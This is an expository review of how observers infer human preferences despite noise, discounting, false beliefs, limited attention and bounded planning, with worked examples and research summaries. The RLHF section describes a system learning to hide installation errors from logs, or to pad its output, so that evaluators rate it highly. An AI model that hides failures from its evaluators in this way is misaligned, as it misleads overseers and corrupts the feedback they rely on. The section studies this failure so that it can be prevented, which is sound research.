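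A second kind of feedback lets the observer check whether noise alone explains the behaviour. Suppose someone's actions imply that two differences in value are 3 and 6 times the noise in the actions, while their answers to questions imply that the same differences are 1 and 2 times the noise in the answers. One reward function fits both if the answers are three times as noisy as the actions. If the answers had implied 1 and 1, no pair of noise levels would fit, and the observer would know that something other than noise was affecting the actions or the answers.

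The ambiguity does more damage when a person attends to some things more than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Their model gives each feature of the task its own precision:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i α_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

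Here τ is a movement, φ_i(τ) is how much of feature i the movement contains, θ_i is how much the person values that feature, and α_i is how consistently they attend to it. If the product α_i θ_i for distance from the laptop is 0.2, the person may be attentive but nearly indifferent (α_i = 1, θ_i = 0.2), or inattentive but quite concerned (α_i = 0.1, θ_i = 2). Misjudging θ_i for this one feature changes how the laptop weighs against the cup, whereas rescaling the whole reward function would not change the best policy. A robot that wrongly infers the person is nearly indifferent will therefore carry hot coffee too close to the laptop.

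In the method developed by Merker and her co-authors, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations from policies that did or did not take the feature into account. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that attend to it. If the person now keeps well away from the laptop, the earlier variation was inattention. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards better than asking at random or passively collecting more data. The researchers have to assume that the request changes what the person pays attention to but not what they want. Somebody who never cared about the laptop might keep away from it just because the robot mentioned it.

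### Short planning and steep discounting

Suppose a person stands on a path with prize A two steps to the left and prize B six steps to the right. The person can collect only one. An observer thinks A is worth 3 to this person and B 10. The person goes to A.

Someone who plans fewer than six steps ahead would do this, because B never enters their plans. So would someone who sees B but discounts it heavily. With a discount factor of δ per step, A wins if 3δ² > 10δ⁶, which means δ must be below about 0.74. Or the observer may have the values wrong, and the person likes A better. (Hyperbolic discounting does not fit at any k. Going from two steps to six can never cut a reward's value to less than a third, and B is worth more than three times as much as A.)

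The observer can learn more by moving B or making it bigger. The table shows what six different people would do.

| | B is 10, six steps away | B is 10, four steps away | B is 10, two steps away | B is 20, six steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans five steps ahead | A | B | B | A |
| Plans three steps ahead | A | A | B | A |
| Discounts with δ = 0.7 | A | B | B | B |
| Discounts with δ = 0.5 | A | A | B | A |
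| Values A at 12, no bias | A | A | A | B |
| Values A at 25, no bias | A | A | A | A |

When the observer moves B to four steps away, the five-step planner can see it, and the discounter with δ = 0.7 values it at 2.40, against 1.47 for A. Both switch to B, while people who really prefer A do not. But discounters with δ below about 0.55 still choose A, as does anyone who plans only two or three steps ahead. The observer has to put both prizes at the same distance to isolate a real preference.

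Doubling the value of B at its original distance separates the five-step planner from the discounter with δ = 0.7. The planner's choice stays the same because B is still more than five steps away. For the discounter, B's discounted value rises from 1.18 to 2.35 and overtakes A's. This test cannot replace the others, since someone who values A at 12 would also switch to B.

The three-step planner and the discounter with δ = 0.5 behave identically in all four columns. A bigger prize at B would separate them, because the discounter walks to B once it is worth more than 48, while the planner won't walk to B at that distance whatever it is worth. An observer who doesn't know δ can work out how large a prize is enough from choices between nearer prizes, which give a lower bound on δ. If the person passes up a prize of 1 one step away for a prize of 3 two steps away, then 3δ² > δ, so δ is above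 one third. Anyone with a δ that high would walk six steps for a prize of 243, so a person who still goes to A is not discounting exponentially.

All of this assumes that a prize is worth the same wherever it lies, which is another exclusion restriction. It also assumes that the observer knows how much more B is worth than A and can double its value, though two boxes of chocolates may not be worth twice as much as one.

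Mistaking a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, may not harm reward inference much. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people of both kinds and had a learner assume the wrong kind for each. It still inferred their rewards better than a learner that assumed noisy rationality.

### False beliefs about how the world works

A person chooses actions for what they expect them to do. In the standard model, the value of an action is

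Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Observers normally fill in the true probabilities. The person uses the ones they believe, and any gap between the two ends up in the estimate of R.

Suppose a heater has two unlabelled buttons, where the left one cools the room and the right one warms it. Someone who presses the left button may want the room cooler and know which button is which, or want it warmer and have the buttons mixed up. Reversing their belief about the buttons has exactly the same effect on their behaviour as reversing what they want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns of the same problem in travel data, where a reward function can absorb beliefs that the model omits. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed will seem to dislike the bridge.

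Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer false beliefs by first observing people in tasks whose rewards are known. If someone trying to warm a room presses the button that cools it, the observer can infer that they have the buttons mixed up, and use this to interpret their later actions when their goal is unknown. The method assumes that the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs, that these beliefs stay the same across tasks, and that the observer knows how the world really works.

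Watching a person do one task with a known goal is not enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they always head for the same target, a learner can explain every action by supposing they believe any action will take them there. Reddy and his co-authors rule this out by using several tasks with different targets, so that a single set of beliefs must explain movement towards all of them. They also try restricting the possible beliefs, so that the person can be wrong about which action does what but not about which outcomes are possible. In simulated grid worlds, both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate, although the restriction helped only when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

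They were much less successful without known rewards. Their algorithm can in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but they report that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to find. An alternative method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The algorithm found that the players flew as though the game ran more slowly than it does. An observer who missed this might conclude from the crashes that they enjoyed crashing. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where each player expected a thruster to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant,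 players landed significantly more often and crashed less. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed, which nobody can observe directly. The assistant also slowed the craft by 30 percent on average, which might help any player, whatever they believed. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted late would also fly as though the game were slower.

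### People who misread the results of their actions

False beliefs should fade as people see the results of their actions, unless they misread those results too. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose two cafés serve a good meal 40 percent and 20 percent of the time, and the user remembers half of all bad meals as good ones. The cafés then seem to serve a good meal 70 percent and 60 percent of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose cafés really are that good. An observer who sees only which café the user visits can never tell whether the user is biased or the cafés are better. The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know how good the cafés are.

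The result concerns a fixed tendency to misread outcomes, whereas *confirmation bias* grows with confidence. The surer the user is that a café is good, the more readily they explain away a bad meal. An observer can detect this by making the user's favourite café serve a long enough run of bad meals. An unbiased user will give up on the café, while a biased one who was confident enough to begin with will keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run can make the observer's error rate as low as they like. The main version requires the user to keep visiting the café throughout the run, but an appendix gives a version that leaves them free to choose.

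The test can fail for a fixed bias. If the user sometimes remembers good meals as bad but never the reverse, they will remember a run of bad meals as accurately as anyone else, so those meals won't reveal the bias. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering is an open question. It matters because few people want an assistant that gives them bad meals to learn how they think.

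### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Companies train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a learning algorithm infers a reward function from the comparisons, and the model is then trained to score well on it. The algorithm's evidence about people's preferences is their judgements, which may rest on false beliefs about the outputs.

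*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that installs software and can hide error messages from the log an evaluator reads. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough of a clean log will prefer a failed installation with hidden errors to one whose log shows the failure. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will then infer that hiding errors is good.

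They model the evaluator as noisily rational about what they believe happened. If o and o′ are two logs, the log-odds of preferring o are

α [(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)]

where G gives the true total reward for each course of events, B contains the evaluator's beliefs about what happened given each log, and (BG)(o) is the total reward they expect after reading o. With deterministic observations, standard RLHF trains a system to maximise how good its behaviour looks. They prove that if the resulting policy differs from the true best one (and neither is optimal by the other's standard), it must either make evaluators overestimate it more, or sacrifice real value to stop them underestimating it. A system might do the second by printing pages of unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

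Knowing the evaluator's beliefs, B, often helps because the learner can then attribute each judgement to the events the evaluator had in mind, but some ambiguity may remain. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two settings equally likely, and their comparisons imply that this log is worth 6 on a scale the learner has already fixed. Success with errors visible and success with errors hidden could each be worth 6, but they could also be worth 10 and 2, or 2 and 10, because only the average affects the evaluator's choices. A machine that settled on the last pair would learn to hide errors even though its model of the evaluator was correct.

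By their Theorem 5.2, unlimited comparisons determine G, up to a constant, exactly when no change to the reward function would alter the total reward for some course of events while averaging out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible log. In a second installation example, no such change exists, so the comparisons determine G up to a constant. One pattern of changes to the total rewards would average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, but no sum of rewards for individual states can produce it.

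Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs, using a simulated evaluator on four versions of their examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The learner that knew the beliefs found it in three cases, but they attribute one of these to luck because the theory still predicted ambiguity there. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

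In practice, someone has to find out what evaluators believe, but nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about a few features that matter to the evaluator. It starts from a real case in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it.

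Suppose the evaluator cares about two features, whether the hand is near the ball and whether it grasps it. If they believe in every video that either both are true or neither is, their ratings reveal only the combined value. One video in which they believe the hand is near but not grasping separates the two values. If they rate this video at 1 and an apparent grasp at 5, grasping adds 4. This works even if the apparent grasp was an illusion, as long as the learner accounts for the evaluator's false belief. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believe they saw (Theorem 2.11).

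The result still requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs. One such model always exists, with "goodness" as its only feature, but it is useless because specifying how much goodness each event contains already requires knowing what the person wants. The paper then relaxes the requirement, so that a learner can use a wrong belief model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but does not test the idea.

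Evaluators also have beliefs about what a system will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a person who prefers a risky route because they expect the trained system to follow it perfectly. If the system is less capable than expected, training on that preference makes it worse. A human study confirmed that beliefs about a system's abilities change the preferences people state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a related case, in which the learner must estimate beliefs about a hidden state from an imperfect model of the world. A reward model can use those beliefs to distinguish histories that end in the same observation, but whether the inferred rewards improve depends on how accurate the beliefs are.

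### Why hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

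An observer who knows q for each patient can find c from the lowest q at which the doctor treats. A doctor who treats when q is 10 percent or higher considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If every patient is either certainly ill or certainly well, all sensible doctors act alike, and the observer can't find c however much data there is.

By Theorem 4.2, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

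m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. In this formula δ is the permitted chance of failure, not a discount factor, and p_c measures how common patients near the threshold are. If probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If nine patients in ten are obvious cases and only the rest are spread evenly, it takes 738.

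The result extends to some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone, and find the threshold as before. An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor ignores may still be able to identify c, but this requires a further technical condition and many more decisions. Assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal is not enough to identify c, even with unlimited data.

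Laidlaw and Russell also allow the doctor to give some evidence too much or too little weight, but they assume that the doctor then chooses the best threshold for treatment, given the true probabilities of illness. A doctor who starts treating at a true probability of 10 percent may have c = 0.1. Alternatively, the doctor may double every small probability in their head and have c = 0.2, which means they consider a missed heart attack only four times as bad as needless treatment. The treatment decisions would be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, the observer would need to ask for the doctor's probability estimates or have the doctor bet on a diagnosis.

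### Watching the same person in several environments

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when a person's beliefs are accurate and their planner is known, their behaviour determines their rewards only up to potential shaping. The note gives one exception, which is that a single environment can determine rewards up to a constant if they depend only on the state and actions have varied enough effects. To see the ambiguity, suppose someone can enrol on a course, which is worth e to them now and brings a benefit b one step later, or do nothing, which is worth zero. With α = 1, the log-odds of enrolling are e + γb. If γ is 0.9 and the log-odds are 3.5, the person may find enrolling unpleasant but value the benefit (e = −1, b = 5), or enjoy enrolling for its own sake (e = 3.5, b = 0). A second environment can remove this ambiguity.

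If the benefit becomes half as likely, the log-odds fall to 1.25. The drop of 2.25 must equal 0.45b, so b is 5 and e is −1. Changing the discount rate would also work. A second person with the same rewards and a γ of 0.5 would have log-odds of 1.5, which gives the same values of b and e. Cao and colleagues' proof about two sufficiently different environments generalises this kind of calculation.

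Results of this sort assume that the observer knows how the person plans. If γ is unknown, the observer can learn only that γb is 4.5 from the two environments, which fits both b = 5 with γ = 0.9 and b = 9 with γ = 0.5. The results also assume that the person knows the environment has changed. Someone who hasn't heard that the benefit is now less likely will keep enrolling as before, with log-odds of 3.5. The observer will then calculate that b is zero and conclude that the person values enrolling itself and not the benefit that may follow.

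### When a bias makes preferences easier to see

Once an observer knows how a person plans, the person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. In the earlier example with prizes A and B, the observer might know that B is worth 10 and A is worth between 0 and 5. A rational person would always walk to B, which reveals nothing more about A. A discounter with δ = 0.7 would walk to A if it is worth more than 10 × 0.7⁴, or about 2.4, so their choice shows whether A is worth more or less than that.

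Chan and colleagues simulated people with several types of bias in 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in each, and gave the learner the correct model of the simulated person. For all but one type of bias, the learner inferred rewards better at some setting of the bias than it did from a rational person. The exception was a distortion in the perceived size of gains and losses.

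In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, each expressing a different preference about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the learner gained almost no information about what they wanted. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged, so the learner gained about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function.

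Noise can also help an observer infer preferences. A rational person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, however slight the preference, but a noisily rational person picks it more often the stronger the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while noisily rational behaviour determines it completely if the observer knows the noise parameter α.

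A learner that modelled the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming noisy rationality could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot's designers know which bias to model.

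## Fitting a named set of biases by Bayesian inference

Chan and colleagues told their simulated learner which bias the person had. Evans and colleagues have the learner infer both the person's preferences and their bias, choosing the bias from a short list. They describe many possible people, each with particular preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculate how likely each would be to act as the real person did. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every combination of preference and bias.

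They define an agent by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The beliefs p(s) assign a probability to each possible state of the world, such as the noodle shop being closed. U is the utility function, the same as the reward function R. The type Y determines whether the agent discounts the future and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. As before, k sets the strength of hyperbolic discounting and α is the precision of choice.

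An agent that knows the state of the world chooses action a in state s with probability

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU_{s,d}[a])

where the expected utility is

EU_{s,d}[a] = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{s′,d+1}[a′]]

The delay d is the number of steps from now until the agent would take the action, so it is 0 for the choice the agent is making now. The last term is an average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the agent expects to take there. The agent predicts a′ with the same choice rule, so the calculation repeats one step further ahead each time until the walk ends.

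Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent uses C(s′, d+1), so it expects to weigh its later options with the discounts it applies to them now. The sophisticated agent uses C(s′, 0), which is how it will choose once it reaches s′. An agent with k = 0 does not discount, so the two predictions are identical.

If the agent is unsure about the state of the world, it also averages over the possible states and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it sees something new, such as a locked door.

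Evans and colleagues wrote these agents in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, as two short functions that call each other. One function chooses actions based on their expected utilities. The other computes those utilities, calling the first to predict the agent's later actions. Adding a bias means editing the program, and the inference software takes the change into account automatically.

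### Two walks to lunch

In the restaurant example, Alice is naive and gives in at a donut shop on her way to the vegetarian cafe, while Beth is sophisticated and takes a detour to reach the cafe. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how an observer can infer their biases and preferences from their routes.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 28, with k = 1 and α = 2. The nearest donut shop is two steps from the start. The short route to the cafe takes five steps and passes another donut shop after three. The long route takes seven steps and passes no donut shops.

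At the start, the cafe is worth 28/6, or about 4.7, by the short route and 28/8, or 3.5, by the long one. A donut from the nearest shop is worth 10/3, or about 3.3. But at the door of the other donut shop, a donut is worth 10, and the cafe, still two steps away, is worth 28/3, or about 9.3. The naive agent assigns a 99 percent probability to walking past that door, but the true probability is 21 percent. The sophisticated agent predicts this correctly, so it values the short route at only about 3.0 and prefers the long one.

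| | Nearest donut shop | Donut shop on the short route | Cafe by the short route | Cafe by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | 6% | 67% | 18% | 9% |
| Sophisticated agent | 35% | 13% | 3% | 49% |

Suppose an observer knows everything about the walker except the type, and thinks the two types are equally likely. If the walker stops at the donut shop on the short route, the probability that the walker is naive is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.13), or 84 percent. If the walker takes the long route to the cafe, the probability that the walker is sophisticated is 85 percent.

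The full method makes this calculation for every combination of beliefs, utilities, type, k and α on a grid:

P(θ|a_{0:T}) ∝ P(a_{0:T}|θ) P(θ)

Here a_{0:T} is the sequence of observed actions and P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each agent before the observer sees any behaviour. Evans and colleagues give each component of θ an independent uniform prior within fixed limits.

### Why utility and discounting trade off

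Usually the observer knows neither the utilities nor k. The next table leaves out noise and sets the utility of a donut at 10. It shows what utility the cafe would need to explain each walk.

| k | Alice stops for a donut on the way to the cafe | Beth takes the long route to the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 to 20 | No value fits |
| 1 | 20 to 30 | 26.7 to 30 |
| 2 | 22 to 50 | 30 to 50 |
| 3 | 22.9 to 70 | 31.4 to 70 |

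If the cafe were worth less than this, both women would go straight to the nearest donut shop. If it were worth more, Alice would resist the donuts, and Beth would take the short route, knowing that she herself would resist them. Beth's walk therefore fits a cafe value of 28 with k = 1 and a value of 45 with k = 2 equally well.

Evans and colleagues' posterior for Beth's detour has a similar shape. When the cafe's utility is low, no discount rate explains the walk, and the best explanations balance the utility and k. Their version also gives each restaurant an immediate utility and a second one step later, so a donut can be pleasant to eat but make the agent feel worse afterwards.

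Under their model, Alice's walk implies that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. Beth may also have been heading for the closed noodle shop. If she was confident that it was open, her walk is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. Otherwise, the walk is not evidence about her taste in noodles.

### Choosing donuts twice and preferring the cafe

Evans and colleagues wanted to show that ignoring biases leads to mistakes even in simple everyday situations. In their clearest case, the observer sees the same person eat lunch twice at the donut chain and once at the cafe, which the person reaches by the same detour as Beth. Counting visits would suggest that this person prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency also infers a preference for donuts, but it has to treat the detour as noise and then makes vague predictions about later choices. The full model instead gives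 a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the person prefers the cafe.

This is weak evidence that the person prefers the cafe. If the two preferences start out equally likely, the three walks raise the odds to only about 1.4 to 1. The odds would be higher if the researchers' prior made very noisy choices less probable. Still, the single detour outweighs the two visits to the donut chain, because a person who simply liked donuts would have had little reason to take the detour.

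### Comparing the model with human judges

The walker in the example is fictional, so nobody can check what the walker really wants. Evans and colleagues therefore asked people to explain the same walks, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

Their first experiment had 120 subjects in two groups. One group saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. All the subjects knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian cafe. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3, which the researchers had taken from a pilot study where people wrote their own. Subjects rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. This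 shows that people find the two types of agent natural, but the earlier walks had already given subjects good reason to doubt that Alice just preferred donuts.

In the second experiment, subjects saw one walk, with no earlier behaviour and no assurance that the walker was well informed, and explained it in their own words. Alice's walk was explained by 31 subjects and Beth's by 40. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories that they could also define in the model. For example, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" was defined as the walker assigning a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open. They then calculated how likely the walk was under each category.

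For both walks, the model's three best explanations were the same as the subjects'. In both sets of ratings, false beliefs and simple preferences also ranked above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency ranks lower in the model because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the table for Alice and Beth. An explanation that works for only a few utilities gets a lower probability than one that works for many, even though the model has no explicit rule against complicated explanations.

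In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the person preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54 percent, compared with the model's 59 percent. Evans and colleagues say that a majority agreed with the model, but their 95 percent interval of 7 points either side includes an even split. The interval is probably also too narrow, since the usual formula gives 7 points as one standard error for 50 people. The subjects were clearly not just counting visits, or nearly all would have chosen donuts, but they may have been evenly divided.

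Agreement with human judges is more relevant here than in most of science, because people separate preferences from mistakes every day, using assumptions that they cannot get from behaviour alone. A model whose explanations of the walks match theirs has probably captured some of those assumptions, but it could also have copied their errors. For example, if people are too quick to attribute a stranger's choice of lunch to temptation, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list two priorities for later work, finding a standard other than human judgement and using more realistic settings.

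### Inferring how long people think

Later researchers have mostly modelled one limitation at a time, in more detail. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, study people who stop planning before they have found the best action. Their example is someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. Under noisy rationality, the probability of an action depends only on how good it is, so the difficulty of finding the route should make no difference.

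They write the probability of an action as a sum over planning budgets b:

P(a|s) = Σ_b P(b) P(a|s; R, b)

The budget might be the number of steps a person looks ahead in a maze, and each person or group has its own distribution P(b). Calculating this sum could take a lot of computation, since the observer has to simulate the person's planning at every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead, so one run gives predictions for all smaller budgets.

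In their maze experiment, the method infers rewards and budgets together, but the agents are simulated. The maze has five exits with unknown rewards, and five agents look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 percent of the agents' actions in new states, compared with 20 percent for noisy rationality and 16 percent for a model with every agent's budget fixed at 20 steps.

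Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards. If so, the method learned the limitation much better than the preferences, though the preferences matter more for a machine that is meant to help. But the agents also choose partly at random, so even a model with the correct rewards would mispredict some actions. Jacob and colleagues do not report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones.

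Jacob and colleagues then turned to human data from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. The budget is the number of times the players reason about how the other will interpret or choose words. The model learned the budgets together with the meanings of the words, but it assumed that both players wanted to succeed. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the speaker's colour 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a version of noisy rationality. With rounds grouped by difficulty, it did worse, at 82.7 percent against 83.5 percent. The budgets looked sensible, since the weakest players seemed to use words literally and stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

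The chess experiment assumes that everyone wants to win. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to estimate how good each position is, then fitted budgets to a separate set of about 75,000 moves. With players grouped by rating, the method correctly predicted 44.17 percent of moves. The best earlier approach, which varies how heavily each group relies on the moves a typical player would make, predicted 43.77 percent. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available per move. That pattern is better evidence for the method than the gain of 0.4 percentage points, because the model had no built-in assumption that slower games allow more thought.

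### Inferring what people fail to notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who plan well but overlook things. In their model, a driver picks a set of objects to pay attention to, C, and then makes the best plan for a world that contains only those objects. The probability of attending to a set is

P(C|s) ∝ exp(V(s,C) − |C| + Σ_i λ_i n_i(C))

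V(s,C) is how well the resulting plan would actually work. The term |C| is the number of objects in the set, included because attention takes effort, and n_i(C) is the number of those objects that are of type i. The weights λ_i are the biases. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative weight for ice, so they would be less likely to attend to ice than its importance justifies.

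The observer looks for the weights that make the driving most probable, averaging over the sets of objects the driver might have noticed. This gives a single best estimate instead of a posterior. The reward function is known throughout. In a small simulated world, the driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but it makes the car slip sideways with a probability of 0.4.

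Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50, and observed each on 125 trips. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but were less successful with parked cars. A crash is so harmful that the value of noticing a parked car usually outweighs any bias against noticing it. Drivers with quite different biases then behave alike, which can make dangerous biases harder to measure than trivial ones.

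They also tested what happens when the observer attributes the driver's behaviour to the reward function instead. They generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and fitted a standard model that allowed for noise, discounting and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. The true driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The fitted one crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal. So a wrong model of attention can cause visible errors in the predictions. These errors appeared because the researchers allowed only a few extra rewards. With a separate reward for every action in every state, the standard model could have matched how often the driver takes each action in each state by representing the bias as rewards.

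The largest test simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world driving. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The method recovered each driver's three biases, which concerned the directions and speeds of nearby vehicles, from 80 nine-second trips. Those 12 minutes of driving were the least it needed to give stable answers. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on real drivers, and inferring rewards and attention together, for future work.

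### An assistant that learns how a user discounts

An earlier project put the restaurant example to practical use. In Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, a user with hyperbolic discounting asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The car proposes each move, and the user can accept it or take over, which costs them some effort c. The user takes over when

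V − Q(a) > c

where V is the value, in the user's eyes, of their own best move and Q(a) is the value of the move that the car proposes.

The car is given what each restaurant is worth to the user, but has to infer k and c. It starts with 2,000 combinations of the two and discards those that don't fit what the user does. In the simulations, it first tries the shortest route. A steep discounter who finds it fairly easy to take over will stop for a doughnut, which lets the car rule out some combinations. On later trips, it takes a route that is two steps longer but avoids the shop. The user accepts this because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of taking over.

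The detour works only for a middle range of c, the penalty for taking over. If the penalty is 0.2 or less, the user overrules the car whenever they disagree, and it learns to drive them to the doughnuts. If it is 0.4 or more, they put up with the shortest route however much they want to stop. The car therefore only has to identify which of a few kinds of user it is dealing with, and doesn't need an exact value of k. Çelikok and colleagues claim only that the method can find a useful model of the user, which may not be the true one.

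Knowing the rewards makes the car's task much easier, because it avoids the kind of ambiguity in the gym example. But it also means the car treats doughnuts as the temptation and the vegan restaurant as the goal from the start, so it would take the same detour for a user who had changed their mind about lunch.

### Priors, computation and missing biases

The limits of a uniform prior can change the answer. In Beth's detour, with no noise and a donut worth 10, suppose that k is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If the observer's prior for the cafe's utility is uniform from 0 to 40, the three values of k have posterior probabilities of 15, 46 and 39 percent. If the upper limit is 100, they become 5, 32 and 62 percent. The most probable discount rate, k, rises from 2 to 3, although Beth's behaviour is the same. More data would usually reduce the effect of the prior, but more detours like this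 one would not, because for each k, every utility that explains this detour would explain the others equally well.

The computation needed for enumeration also grows quickly. Suppose there are three kinds of restaurant, each with an immediate and a delayed utility, and the observer tries ten values for each utility. That makes a million utility functions. With ten values each for k, α and the agent's confidence that the noodle shop is open, and three types of agent, the grid contains 2.1 billion agents. (The consistent type needs no k.) The computer has to work out how each would plan its walk. Evans and colleagues use dynamic programming, which stores and reuses intermediate results, but each new bias with ten possible strengths still multiplies the number of agents by ten.

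Planning is already hard for a single agent that is unsure about the world. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017), in the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, point out that the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially. Dynamic programming helps, they note, but doesn't solve the problem. A single best estimate, like the one Banerjee and colleagues use, takes less computation than a full posterior. But for Beth it would give one utility and one k, without showing that many other pairs explain her walk just as well.

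Researchers also have to decide which biases to include. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a companion paper from 2015 extended the restaurant model to agents that plan greedily, plan only a few steps ahead, or estimate the value of their plans by random simulation. *What are biases, anyway?* notes that biases do not all take the same form. The strength of discounting is a number, a false belief is a probability distribution, and naivety is a mistake in how an agent predicts its own choices, so a programmer can't cover them all by adding parameters to one formula.

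A mechanism missing from the list can also look like one that is on it. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes perfectly patient people whose estimates of how much they will enjoy future events are noisy. They sensibly adjust these estimates towards what they would expect on average, and so they choose as though they were discounting the future. A learner whose list included only discounting would infer that they are impatient. It might then remove temptations when they need a clearer idea of what the future will be like.

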